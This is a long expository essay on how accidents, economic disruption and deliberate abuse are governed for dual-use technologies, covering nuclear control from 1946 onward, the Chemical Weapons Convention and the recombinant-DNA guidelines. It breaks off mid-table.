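# Governing dual-use general-purpose technologies against accidents, economic disruption and deliberate abuse

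## Three kinds of harm and the tools against them

Governments, companies and scientists govern dual-use general-purpose technologies through laws, voluntary codes and technical safeguards, which they use to try to keep these widely useful technologies from doing harm. Since 1945, these efforts have covered atomic energy, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, modern biology and artificial intelligence (AI). Each has raised much the same worries: that it will cause accidents, disrupt the economy by working well, or be used to hurt people. The remedies differ considerably, and a remedy for one harm can leave another untouched or make it worse.

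### General purpose and dual use

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who brought the term "general-purpose technology" into economics in the 1990s, defined it as a technology that many sectors use, that keeps improving over a long period, and that prompts further inventions in those sectors. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) uses a very similar definition, and its examples include steam engines, electricity, chemical engineering, semiconductors and the internet. Atomic energy does not meet this definition because it never spread far beyond power stations, medicine and weapons. Molecular manufacturing, a proposal to build products with programmable machines that position molecules, does not yet exist. Both are still relevant here because people set out to govern them expecting that they would change nearly everything.

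"Dual use" in its older sense describes a technology with both civilian and military applications. The wider sense, now common, describes a technology with both beneficial and harmful uses. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) applies both senses to AI.

Chemistry shows why general-purpose technologies are so often dual-use. Before the First World War, German chemists learned to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air. Ammonia is used to make both fertiliser and explosives, and one of its products, ammonium nitrate, can serve as either. A badly kept store of ammonium nitrate exploded in the port of Beirut in 2020 and killed more than two hundred people. In Oklahoma City in 1995, a bomber used the same compound to kill 168. Even when used as intended, synthetic nitrogen ruined the Chilean industry that had supplied the world with natural nitrate.

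A general-purpose technology supplies some basic operation, such as joining atoms, moving energy or processing information, that other people can use for good or bad aims. This makes it dual-use, but a dual-use technology need not be general-purpose. A laboratory strain of influenza, for example, may be useful only to a few vaccine researchers and still be dual-use. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that when a technology can help or harm depending on its use, controls on the technology are hard to enact and may miss their target, while controls on its use require enforcement against many scattered people and soon conflict with their liberties.

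### What separates the harms

An accident is unintended harm caused by a failure, an escape or an unforeseen effect. The people involved generally want safety, even if they disagree about how much to spend on it, so they have reason to report faults and share what they learn. The hazard also does not adapt to what they do. For example, publishing an inspection schedule does not speed up corrosion.

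Deliberate abuse is harm that a person, group or state causes on purpose with the technology. An adversary benefits from knowing the schedule, looks for the weakest safeguard and changes method when a defence succeeds, so past frequencies are a poor guide to the risk. An adversary can also arrange, at any time, a combination of faults that would occur by chance only once in a million years.

Economic disruption is the loss of jobs, income, industries or bargaining power that a technology causes by working as intended. It grows as the technology succeeds, and there is no fault to repair or culprit to catch. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, place job losses and monopoly within a broader class of "structural" harms, in which a technology changes the conditions under which people compete. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. On one contested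 reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped cause the First World War, even though the trains ran as designed.

The boundaries between the three kinds of harm are not sharp. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also recount the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. The car detected the victim in time to brake and avoid the collision, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an over-sensitive one might make the car look bad next to its competitors. Nobody intended a death, so judged by intent this was an accident. A better sensor would not have prevented it, but a change in what the company rewarded might have. Negligence of this sort still counts as an accident, but it calls for different tools than honest error does.

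### The tools

Licensing requires official permission before an activity begins, a person practises or a product goes on sale. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) stress how much work this gives the licensing agency. Before a vaccine goes on sale in the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the trials and the labelling and in some cases inspects the factory. Such review works best when the test resembles real use, as a crash test resembles a common road collision, but testers of a general-purpose technology have no complete list of uses to imitate.

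Monitoring means inspection, reporting, auditing or surveillance that shows what developers and users are doing. Registration is a form of monitoring because it informs the government without requiring its approval. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) treats registers of frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) as infrastructure for making and applying other rules. Monitoring conflicts with trade secrets, according to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026). Governments can also abuse surveillance, according to an early nanotechnology text from the Foresight Institute.

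Research restrictions apply before a product exists. They include pauses, bans, funding conditions, secrecy rules and limits on publication. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, research is easier to control than it may seem, because public agencies pay for much of it and the researchers in a risky field tend to be few and to know one another.

Stewardship is the care that developers take of a technology from design to disposal. Some of it rests on legal duties and some on soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and commitments without direct legal force. Stewardship uses developers' knowledge of the technology, which is usually better than the regulator's, but voluntary codes work only while developers are willing to follow them.

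Export controls require permission to send goods, software or knowledge abroad. They work best at a choke point, meaning a scarce material, machine or service that the technology cannot do without. Guha and colleagues explain that governments turned to controlling the hardware that runs software because software itself is hard to stop at a border, and that companies may then alter their products to escape the rule.

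Liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it afterwards. Insurance spreads that cost, and an insurer can charge careless clients more. Both require an identifiable defendant with enough money, which rules out most terrorists and, for a large enough catastrophe, most companies. Adjustment aid helps the people a technology displaces without restricting the technology itself. It can take the form of income support, retraining or money for regions that lose an industry.

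### Where the tools conflict

Guha and colleagues distinguish two ways a rule can go wrong. It may be so poorly matched to the harm that compliance does little to reduce it, or it may serve one public value at the expense of another. Openness is a clear example of such a conflict. When developers publish a design, outsiders can find faults the developers missed, which has helped a great deal in computer security. But publication also helps people with bad intentions or too little training. Which effect is larger probably depends on how quickly the damage can be repaired. A software company can patch a published flaw within days, but the recipe for a pathogen can't be withdrawn once it has been published.

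Licensing raises a different conflict, because it can reduce accidents and still move wealth towards the companies that already hold a licence. Guha and colleagues report studies in which the quality of care improved after health occupations were licensed for the first time. They also cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug or biological product to the American market at $1.141 billion, based on a sample of 63 products that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. The licence accounts for only part of that sum, but a system that demands long trials favours companies that can afford them. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, makes the same argument about AI, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the costs of approval before release more easily than a start-up can.

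The table sets out what the definitions alone would lead one to expect. The history since 1945 is the test.

| Tool | Accidents | Economic disruption | Deliberate abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Strong if tests resemble real use | May worsen it by protecting incumbents | Stops those who apply, misses those who evade |
| Monitoring | Strong; small failures give warning | Measures the damage only | Useful where hiding is hard |
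| Research restriction | Buys time for study | Delays it | Useful until the knowledge spreads |
| Stewardship | Strong while developers pay for failures | Weak | Weak once the product is sold |
| Export control | Slight | Mixed; moves gains between countries | Strong at a choke point |
| Liability and insurance | Strong if the cause is traceable | Weak; lawful competition is no wrong | Weak against attackers, some effect on careless suppliers |
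| Adjustment aid | None | Direct, if it comes in time | None |

### Collingridge's dilemma

Any of these tools can also be used at the wrong time. The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course easily but knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

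The effects of a young technology are hard to predict because they depend on what people build with it and how everyone else adjusts, which no laboratory can observe in advance. The same adjustment later makes the technology hard to control, because companies have invested in it, workers have trained for it, and both will resist a change. The car was one of Collingridge's own examples. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up.

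*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with the experience of the following decades and finds it real but much less crippling than its starkest versions imply. Regulators did well where the technology was new but the harm was familiar, as when a new factory process gives off chemicals whose effects are already known. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, despite knowing little about rare disasters, because competent organisations ran the systems and could build in several layers of protection. The article concedes, however, that a few decades of low death tolls may be too short a trial for very rare events. Control went badly where the harm came by a route nobody had identified, as when chlorofluorocarbons turned out to destroy ozone. It also went badly where the outcome depended on what people chose to do with a versatile capability, or where a single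 loose name, such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology or AI, covered many different activities. General-purpose technologies are versatile by definition and usually go by a loose name, so the dilemma should be harder to escape for them than for reactors or airliners.

It should also affect the three harms unequally. Abuse is often easy to foresee. By August 1945, nobody needed further experience to know that fission could make a bomb. Knowledge of accidents builds up as a technology is used, through small failures that come before large ones. Economic disruption becomes visible only after a technology has spread, when the interests behind the technology are strongest, so rules on disruption are likely to come last, if at all.

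Collingridge concluded that society should choose technologies and policies that people can still correct, rather than try harder to predict. Genus and Stirling list some ways to do this: keep several technical options open, make performance less sensitive to error, and stop any one system from becoming too entrenched. On this view, many small units are better than a few huge ones. This advice is in tension with the case for regulating at choke points, because a government can easily license and inspect an industry with five plants but would find that industry very hard to give up.

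### Framing, path dependence and how to prove them

Risk framing, the choice of which harm to treat as the problem, influences which experts get involved and therefore which tools they bring. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw this in AI policy in 2019. People who worried about misuse looked to biotechnology for lessons and discussed reviewing papers before publication, while those who worried about accidents turned to engineers and asked for more robust systems. Social scientists, many of whom study harms that nobody wanted, had been slow to join in. People can also leave a harm out of a framing while still taking it seriously. Brundage and colleagues excluded mass unemployment from their study of malicious use, but in the same passage called such indirect threats real and urgent.

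Path dependence is the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives difficult or unlikely. An argument about danger may hold attention for a year or two. If it produces a statute, an agency full of toxicologists and a set of approved test methods in that time, its effects can last for decades after people have turned to other issues.

Such explanations are easy to give afterwards but hard to prove, because officials may adopt a framing only because they already want the rule that goes with it. *Showing Ideas as Causes* (Parsons 2002) develops a test for this problem in a study of the European Union's origins. Suppose two French diplomats in the same office in 1950 had similar backgrounds and party sympathies, but one wanted a supranational federation with Germany and the other an informal partnership with Britain. Their circumstances could not explain the difference, so their ideas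 probably would. To show that an idea also decided the policy, a researcher must establish that the alternatives could have won support, and that leaders acted on their own view and used their control of the agenda to build a majority for it. Parsons finds that France met these conditions, and that its insistence gave Europe stronger common institutions than its partners would have chosen. In Parsons's account, path dependence helped keep those institutions in place after 1958 but had not steered anyone towards them before then.

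The equivalent for a technology rule would be officials in one agency, under the same statute and the same lobbying, who wanted different rules because they saw different dangers. The case would also need a rival draft that could realistically have been adopted, and a decision-maker who chose between the drafts because of the framing. Other explanations need the same scrutiny, since an industry may have asked for the narrow rule or the agency may have lacked the legal power to write a wider one.

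James Mahoney, in an article on process tracing (the close study of evidence within a single case), grades tests of this kind by their strength. A hypothesis that fails a "hoop" test is rejected. For example, if the framing reached the drafters only after they had settled the text, it did not cause the text. "Smoking gun" evidence comes close to proof, and minutes in which drafters strike out a clause on jobs because they are writing a safety law would qualify. The framing's vocabulary in a statute's preamble is only weak, "straw in the wind" evidence, since people write preambles to justify what they have already decided. Path dependence needs separate evidence that the framing lost its influence and the rule survived because it had become too hard to change.

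## Nuclear and chemical technology, 1945–1997: ownership, licensing and inspection

The public first knew atomic energy as a weapon, so governments began by addressing deliberate abuse, particularly by states, years before anyone sold electricity from a reactor. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there could be no adequate military defence against atomic bombs and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. They called for international control, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to propose how it might work.

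A committee under Dean Acheson, the American Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants to study international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the nuclear expertise. The other three were company executives. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The five consultants had first looked for a way to make inspection work, but they unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail.

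### Why inspection alone would fail

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons require the same ore, processed in much the same plants. If a treaty banned only the weapons, inspectors would have to judge what people intended to do with material they could legally hold. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium isotopes, would need 300 inspectors. Besides checking meters, the inspectors would have to keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working.

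The consultants doubted that anyone good would take a job that involved only policing. Such inspectors would soon know less than the engineers they were watching, and they could not search intelligently for a factory without understanding how it worked. The consultants gave more weight to a political objection than to these technical ones. Every question an inspector put to a citizen would publicly challenge the good faith of that citizen's country, and a government that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first.

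### Dangerous and safe activities

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every operation the report classed as dangerous. Running such an operation outside the authority would be illegal. Controlling the two materials would restrict all nuclear work, because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction and thorium is useful only to someone who already has uranium.

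An activity counted as dangerous if, as it stood or after subtle alterations, it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235 of sufficient quality, and building the weapon. Mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives therefore went to the Authority. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine and operating small research reactors, as well as power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which contains an added isotope that makes it unsuitable for bombs but not for generating power.

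The Authority would license power reactors but keep ownership of their fuel. A country wanting a reactor would submit its design, and the Authority would check, for instance, that nobody could slip uranium or thorium into the structure to breed new bomb material. It would then lease the fuel to the country. Its engineers would visit often, mainly to give advice, and would see everything an inspector needed to. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the Authority's own plants and half from licensed ones.

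This arrangement made monitoring much easier because, as Barnard and colleagues wrote, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, and no one has to prove what the ore is for.

The words "safe" and "dangerous" referred only to the risk that a technology would be used to make bombs. A large power reactor near a city counted as safe if its fuel was hard to turn into a weapon, however much radioactivity it might release in an accident.

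### Warning time

The Acheson–Lilienthal report relied on other countries having time to arm themselves or act together if a government seized the Authority's plants on its soil. It did not claim that the Authority could defend them. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that the seizing government's rivals would have similar ones. According to the report, it would take a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. Diverting the fuel of a licensed power reactor might take two or three years.

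The weak point was denaturing. On 9 April 1946, less than two weeks after publication, a group of Manhattan Project scientists issued a correction through the State Department. According to Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021), they estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. If a hidden plant already existed, it was not safe to assume even one year's warning. The position was worse for plutonium, because better bomb designs could overcome the unwanted isotopes, and tests proved such designs by the end of the 1940s.

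Nuclear Policy 101 also criticizes the consultants more broadly for believing that whoever struck first would win, and therefore asking for controls stricter than the Soviet Union would accept. It argues that a country able to strike back might deter an attack. This criticism has some merit, but the missile submarines and hardened silos that later made retaliation credible did not exist in 1946.

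### The Baruch Plan

President Truman gave the negotiation to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who kept the Authority but added penalties. The consultants had deliberately left these out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch demanded fixed punishments for offences such as seizing a plant or separating bomb material without permission, and said that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. His reason was that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs only after the system of control was working.

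Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban the weapons and only then discuss how to verify the ban, and the veto would stay. Each government wanted the other to give up its main advantage first, which was the bomb for the Americans and the secrecy of their programme for the Soviets. At the end of December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped it going further.

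Baruch's insistence on the veto probably did not decide the matter. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, draws on Stalin's papers and reports that Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Stalin did approve an offer of permanent international inspection in November 1946, but he did so after one of his scientific advisers warned that the Soviet position looked like opposition to any verification. Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) reports that the American administration had lost whatever hope it had for the plan by the middle of 1946. It calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI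 Governance Research* (2025), AI policy researchers mostly treat the plan as a warning.

### Monopoly and secrecy in the United States

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress did at home what the consultants had proposed for the world. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to own all fissionable material in the country and every plant able to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Researchers and doctors could borrow material, but never enough for a weapon. Section 11 abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. The Act created the fullest state monopoly that the United States has imposed on a civilian technology. Some people later wanted to restrict nanotechnology similarly, by confining it to the military.

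The 1946 Act also made some information secret without an official having to classify it. Any information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power was "Restricted Data" from the moment it existed, unless the AEC released it. Lawyers call such information "born classified". On its face, the rule covers a private citizen who works out a bomb design from library books. The government tested that reading in 1979, when it obtained an injunction to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

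The secrecy rule is a fair test of whether framing shapes law, because Congress could have chosen a more open draft. The original bill, according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, had a section titled "Dissemination of Information" that called for releasing information "with the utmost liberality". By the time Truman signed the Act in August, a section titled "Control of Information" had replaced it. But in February 1946 the public had learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had been after atomic secrets, and the Army lobbied for tight control throughout. The change may owe as much to the spy ring and the Army's lobbying as to the habit of thinking of atomic energy as a weapon.

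### Promoter and regulator

By 1954 Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors, and American companies wanted to enter the business. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. A company needed separate permits to build and operate a reactor, and had to show that the public would have adequate protection. The government owned the fuel until 1964, when, according to the editorial notes to the US Code, Congress dropped its finding that public ownership was essential to national security.

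The same Act required the AEC to encourage the industry it was licensing, and the two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build the Fermi fast reactor near Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers reported that they lacked enough information to be sure it could run at that site without danger to the public. The AEC issued the construction permit anyway, reasoning that the questions could be settled before the reactor operated, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision in 1961. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

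Officials paid attention to accidents despite the weapons framing. In 1946 Congress ordered the AEC to take material back from anyone who failed to meet its safety standards, and within a year or so the AEC had a committee of reactor safety experts. The framing affected safety regulation less directly, through monopoly and secrecy, which had put nearly everyone who understood reactors on the government's payroll or under contract to it. By 1954 no other body could have judged a design. Congress wanted an industry quickly, so it made the AEC responsible for both development and safety, as no other agency could do either. Critics attacked this combination for much of the next twenty years, especially over whether emergency cooling would work. In 1974 Congress split the AEC, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and moving development and weapons elsewhere. The delay looks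 more like path dependence than the continuing influence of the weapons framing.

In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers were willing to cover $60 million, and manufacturers said they would not build without protection from liability. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million, or 8 percent of the Brookhaven estimate for property damage alone.

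The Price-Anderson Act guaranteed some compensation after an accident and allowed the nuclear industry to begin. It also removed most of the financial pressure that liability is supposed to put on careless operators, leaving the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, to make them operate safely. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share of the compensation with a pool to which every reactor owner must contribute after a serious accident at any plant. This gives owners a reason to care how safely their competitors operate. The pool and private insurance now total about $16 billion, and in 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

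The NRC has come under pressure to move faster. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In 2026 it is still a separate safety regulator, but it has a growing duty to avoid unnecessarily limiting the industry.

### Counting material

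The international system that emerged was close to the one the consultants had rejected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons may run enrichment plants and reactors. In return, they promise not to make bombs and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check their nuclear material. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals and do not have to accept these inspections.

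The checks, known as safeguards, work like a bank audit. Each plant keeps books on its material. Inspectors weigh and sample what is there, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. At the end of a period they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

*(opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock*

Records of nuclear material almost never match measurements exactly, because no one can measure the contents of pipes and tanks perfectly. The IAEA therefore had to decide how much missing material would matter and how soon it needed to know. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, and aims to detect its loss within roughly the time needed to turn it into a bomb.

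| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

This puts numbers on the warning time of 1946, but they leave little margin. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and critics say that a skilled designer could manage with much less. Missing material is also harder to detect at large plants. If a factory separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its operators can measure the flow only to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and more frequent measurements reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

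### What Iraq changed

Material accounting can show that a country's declared stocks are in order, but not that the country has declared everything. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted regular inspections, and the IAEA had found nothing wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, a research centre the agency had been visiting. The programme's methods included separating uranium isotopes with giant electromagnets, which few people had expected because American engineers had abandoned the technique as wasteful after using it in the Second World War.

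The IAEA's members responded by having the agency check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. Inspectors began wiping surfaces for traces of enriched uranium, and the agency made more use of satellite images and of intelligence supplied by governments. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, nuclear research and production of equipment such as centrifuges, and must admit inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. More than 140 countries have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary.

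Iran shows the limits of this system. An exiled opposition group revealed the country's secret facilities in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The IAEA then investigated and reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. A deal in 2015 limited the programme and gave inspectors wide access, but the United States left it in 2018 and Iran gradually stopped complying. The IAEA has no power to punish anyone, and the Security Council's permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

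In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. By the end of that year the IAEA could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, roughly ten significant quantities. Elsewhere the Non-Proliferation Treaty has held better than most people expected in the 1960s. As of 2026, almost every country belongs to it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states; India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined; and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

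### Banning a purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Nobody could have put the world's dangerous chemicals under a single owner, because thousands of companies make or use them. Chlorine, used as a weapon in 1915, is now a standard treatment for drinking water. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack.

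Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion, the legality of a toxic chemical depends on its intended use. A waterworks may hold tonnes of chlorine, but putting the same chlorine in a bomb is illegal. The rule also covers chemicals that nobody had invented when the convention took effect in 1997. The Novichok nerve agent used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was a chemical weapon even though it was on none of the convention's lists. Members added this family of agents to the lists the following year.

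The lists, or schedules, determine what companies must report and where inspectors go.

- Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin, with few or no peaceful uses. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks.
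- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year must declare it, and above 200 tonnes it must accept inspection.

Many other plants that make organic chemicals must also file declarations, even if they handle no scheduled chemicals. According to Wasil and colleagues, the founders of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) modelled it on the IAEA. It carries out roughly 240 industrial inspections a year among some 5,000 sites. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, though none ever has. Blocking one takes a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council.

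The criterion depends on motive, which inspectors cannot see. The consultants of 1946 had tried to design out this weakness. Inspectors look instead for amounts, equipment and records that do not fit the stated purpose. This works better for a factory making tonnes than for a small laboratory, and it works badly when a government lies. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over a stockpile, but it kept back part of its programme and went on using chemical weapons. In 2021 the other members responded by suspending some of its rights.

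Members have still destroyed all of the chemical agents they declared under the convention, roughly 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. The OPCW has 193 members, and its main task in 2026 is to stop new weapons from appearing and to find what remains in Syria, where the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 has let inspectors return.

The convention's term "permitted", like the term "safe" in 1946, does not refer to the risk of accidents. In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant made the gas from phosgene, for a purpose the convention would allow. Separate agencies and inspectors enforce the industrial safety laws that cover such disasters.

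### Scarcity, size and small numbers

The materials and plants needed for nuclear weapons made them easier to control. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI and international law, notes that nuclear energy relies on "specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world" and that bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide. Uranium proved more common than expected, but enriching it and separating plutonium still took large plants and scarce skills. For the first decade governments also paid for nearly everything, so only a few parties had to agree. The chemical regime could not rely on scarce materials and had to deal with many more companies. Control was still easier because an army needs tonnes of agent and most chemical firms did not want to be in the weapons business.

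Neither regime did much about economic disruption. In 1946 there seemed little reason to, because the scientists whom Barnard and colleagues relied on expected atomic power to supplement coal and oil, not compete with them. The economic questions the consultants raised were about paying for mines and sharing out electricity. Congress, however, predicted "profound changes in our present way of life" in the 1946 Act, and required the AEC to report on the social and economic effects of any commercial use before licensing it. When private reactors became a real prospect in 1954, Congress replaced that duty with a finding that the technology was of practical value, and kept only a review of whether a licence would harm competition. The Chemical Weapons Convention's article on economic development is meant to keep controls from hampering the chemical trade. It offers nothing to people who, like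 Chile's nitrate workers, lose their living to an entirely peaceful chemical process.

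## Genetic engineering, 1973–2026: a research pause, containment and two systems of rules

The first worry about genetic engineering was a laboratory accident, and the scientists doing the work raised it themselves. They were making recombinant DNA, which is DNA cut from one organism and joined to DNA from another. An experimenter attaches the foreign DNA to a vector, usually a virus or a small ring of bacterial DNA called a plasmid. The vector carries the foreign DNA into a host cell, which copies it each time the cell divides.

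In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, began work on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents. She later proposed putting its DNA into bacteria. The most convenient host was *Escherichia coli*, many strains of which live in the human gut. Yi (2025) traces the first safety worries to the summer of 1971, when other biologists heard of the plan. Berg postponed the experiment. By mid-1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a method that any competent laboratory could copy. That July, scientists at a conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

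### The pause of 1974

The academy formed a committee under Berg. Its eleven members, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself independently, such as a plasmid. Other work with animal DNA could continue, with care. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to start writing guidelines, and called for an international meeting. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

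Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal with that of 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Berg's committee, however, was worried about mistakes rather than an enemy. Scientists everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This was fairly easy because few laboratories could yet do the experiments, and most of those depended on public grants.

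### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers had invited people who worked with recombinant DNA or were considering it, and experts on its possible hazards. On the last day the participants went through a draft statement section by section and voted on amendments by show of hands. According to *Asilomar '75* (2008), a blog post about Berg's recollections, James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed any regulation but lost.

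The meeting agreed that most of the work should resume. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), scientists should design containment into each experiment and match its effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as they could. Nobody could estimate the risk well, so precautions would be strict at first and change with the evidence. Participants deferred a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The organisers dropped a section on how to check compliance because the meeting had not discussed it.

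NIH adopted the Asilomar rules temporarily while a committee wrote stricter and more detailed ones. The committee had three drafts by the end of 1975 and voted on them item by item. Most of the critics who had written in about an earlier version thought it was too lax. NIH published the resulting guidelines in June 1976. It could punish violations by cutting off a researcher's funding, but only for work it paid for. Other federal agencies soon imposed the guidelines on their own grantees, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), and most companies followed them voluntarily.

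### Matching containment to risk

The guidelines relied on two kinds of barrier. Physical containment keeps organisms in the room, and it had four levels:

- P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches and standard hygiene.
- P2 added limits on who could enter during an experiment, a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and cabinets for work that produced a lot of spray.
- P3 required a laboratory separate from public areas, with air flowing inwards and all open vessels inside safety cabinets.
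- P4 was an isolated building or suite with airlocks, compulsory showers and treated air and waste, like those built for the deadliest viruses.

Biological containment uses a host and vector that can hardly survive outside the laboratory. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes three levels for *E. coli*. EK1 combined the common laboratory strain K12, which rarely settles in a healthy gut, with a vector that was unlikely to spread. An EK2 system had further genetic weaknesses and had to pass laboratory tests. An EK3 system also had to pass tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

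The source of the foreign DNA determined the combination. The committee assumed that DNA from species closer to humans was more dangerous, because its genes might work in the human body or it might carry hidden viruses that infect people. These were the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher inserts a random mixture of fragments:

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
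|---|---|---|
| Primates | P4, or P3 with the stronger biological level | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 | EK2 |
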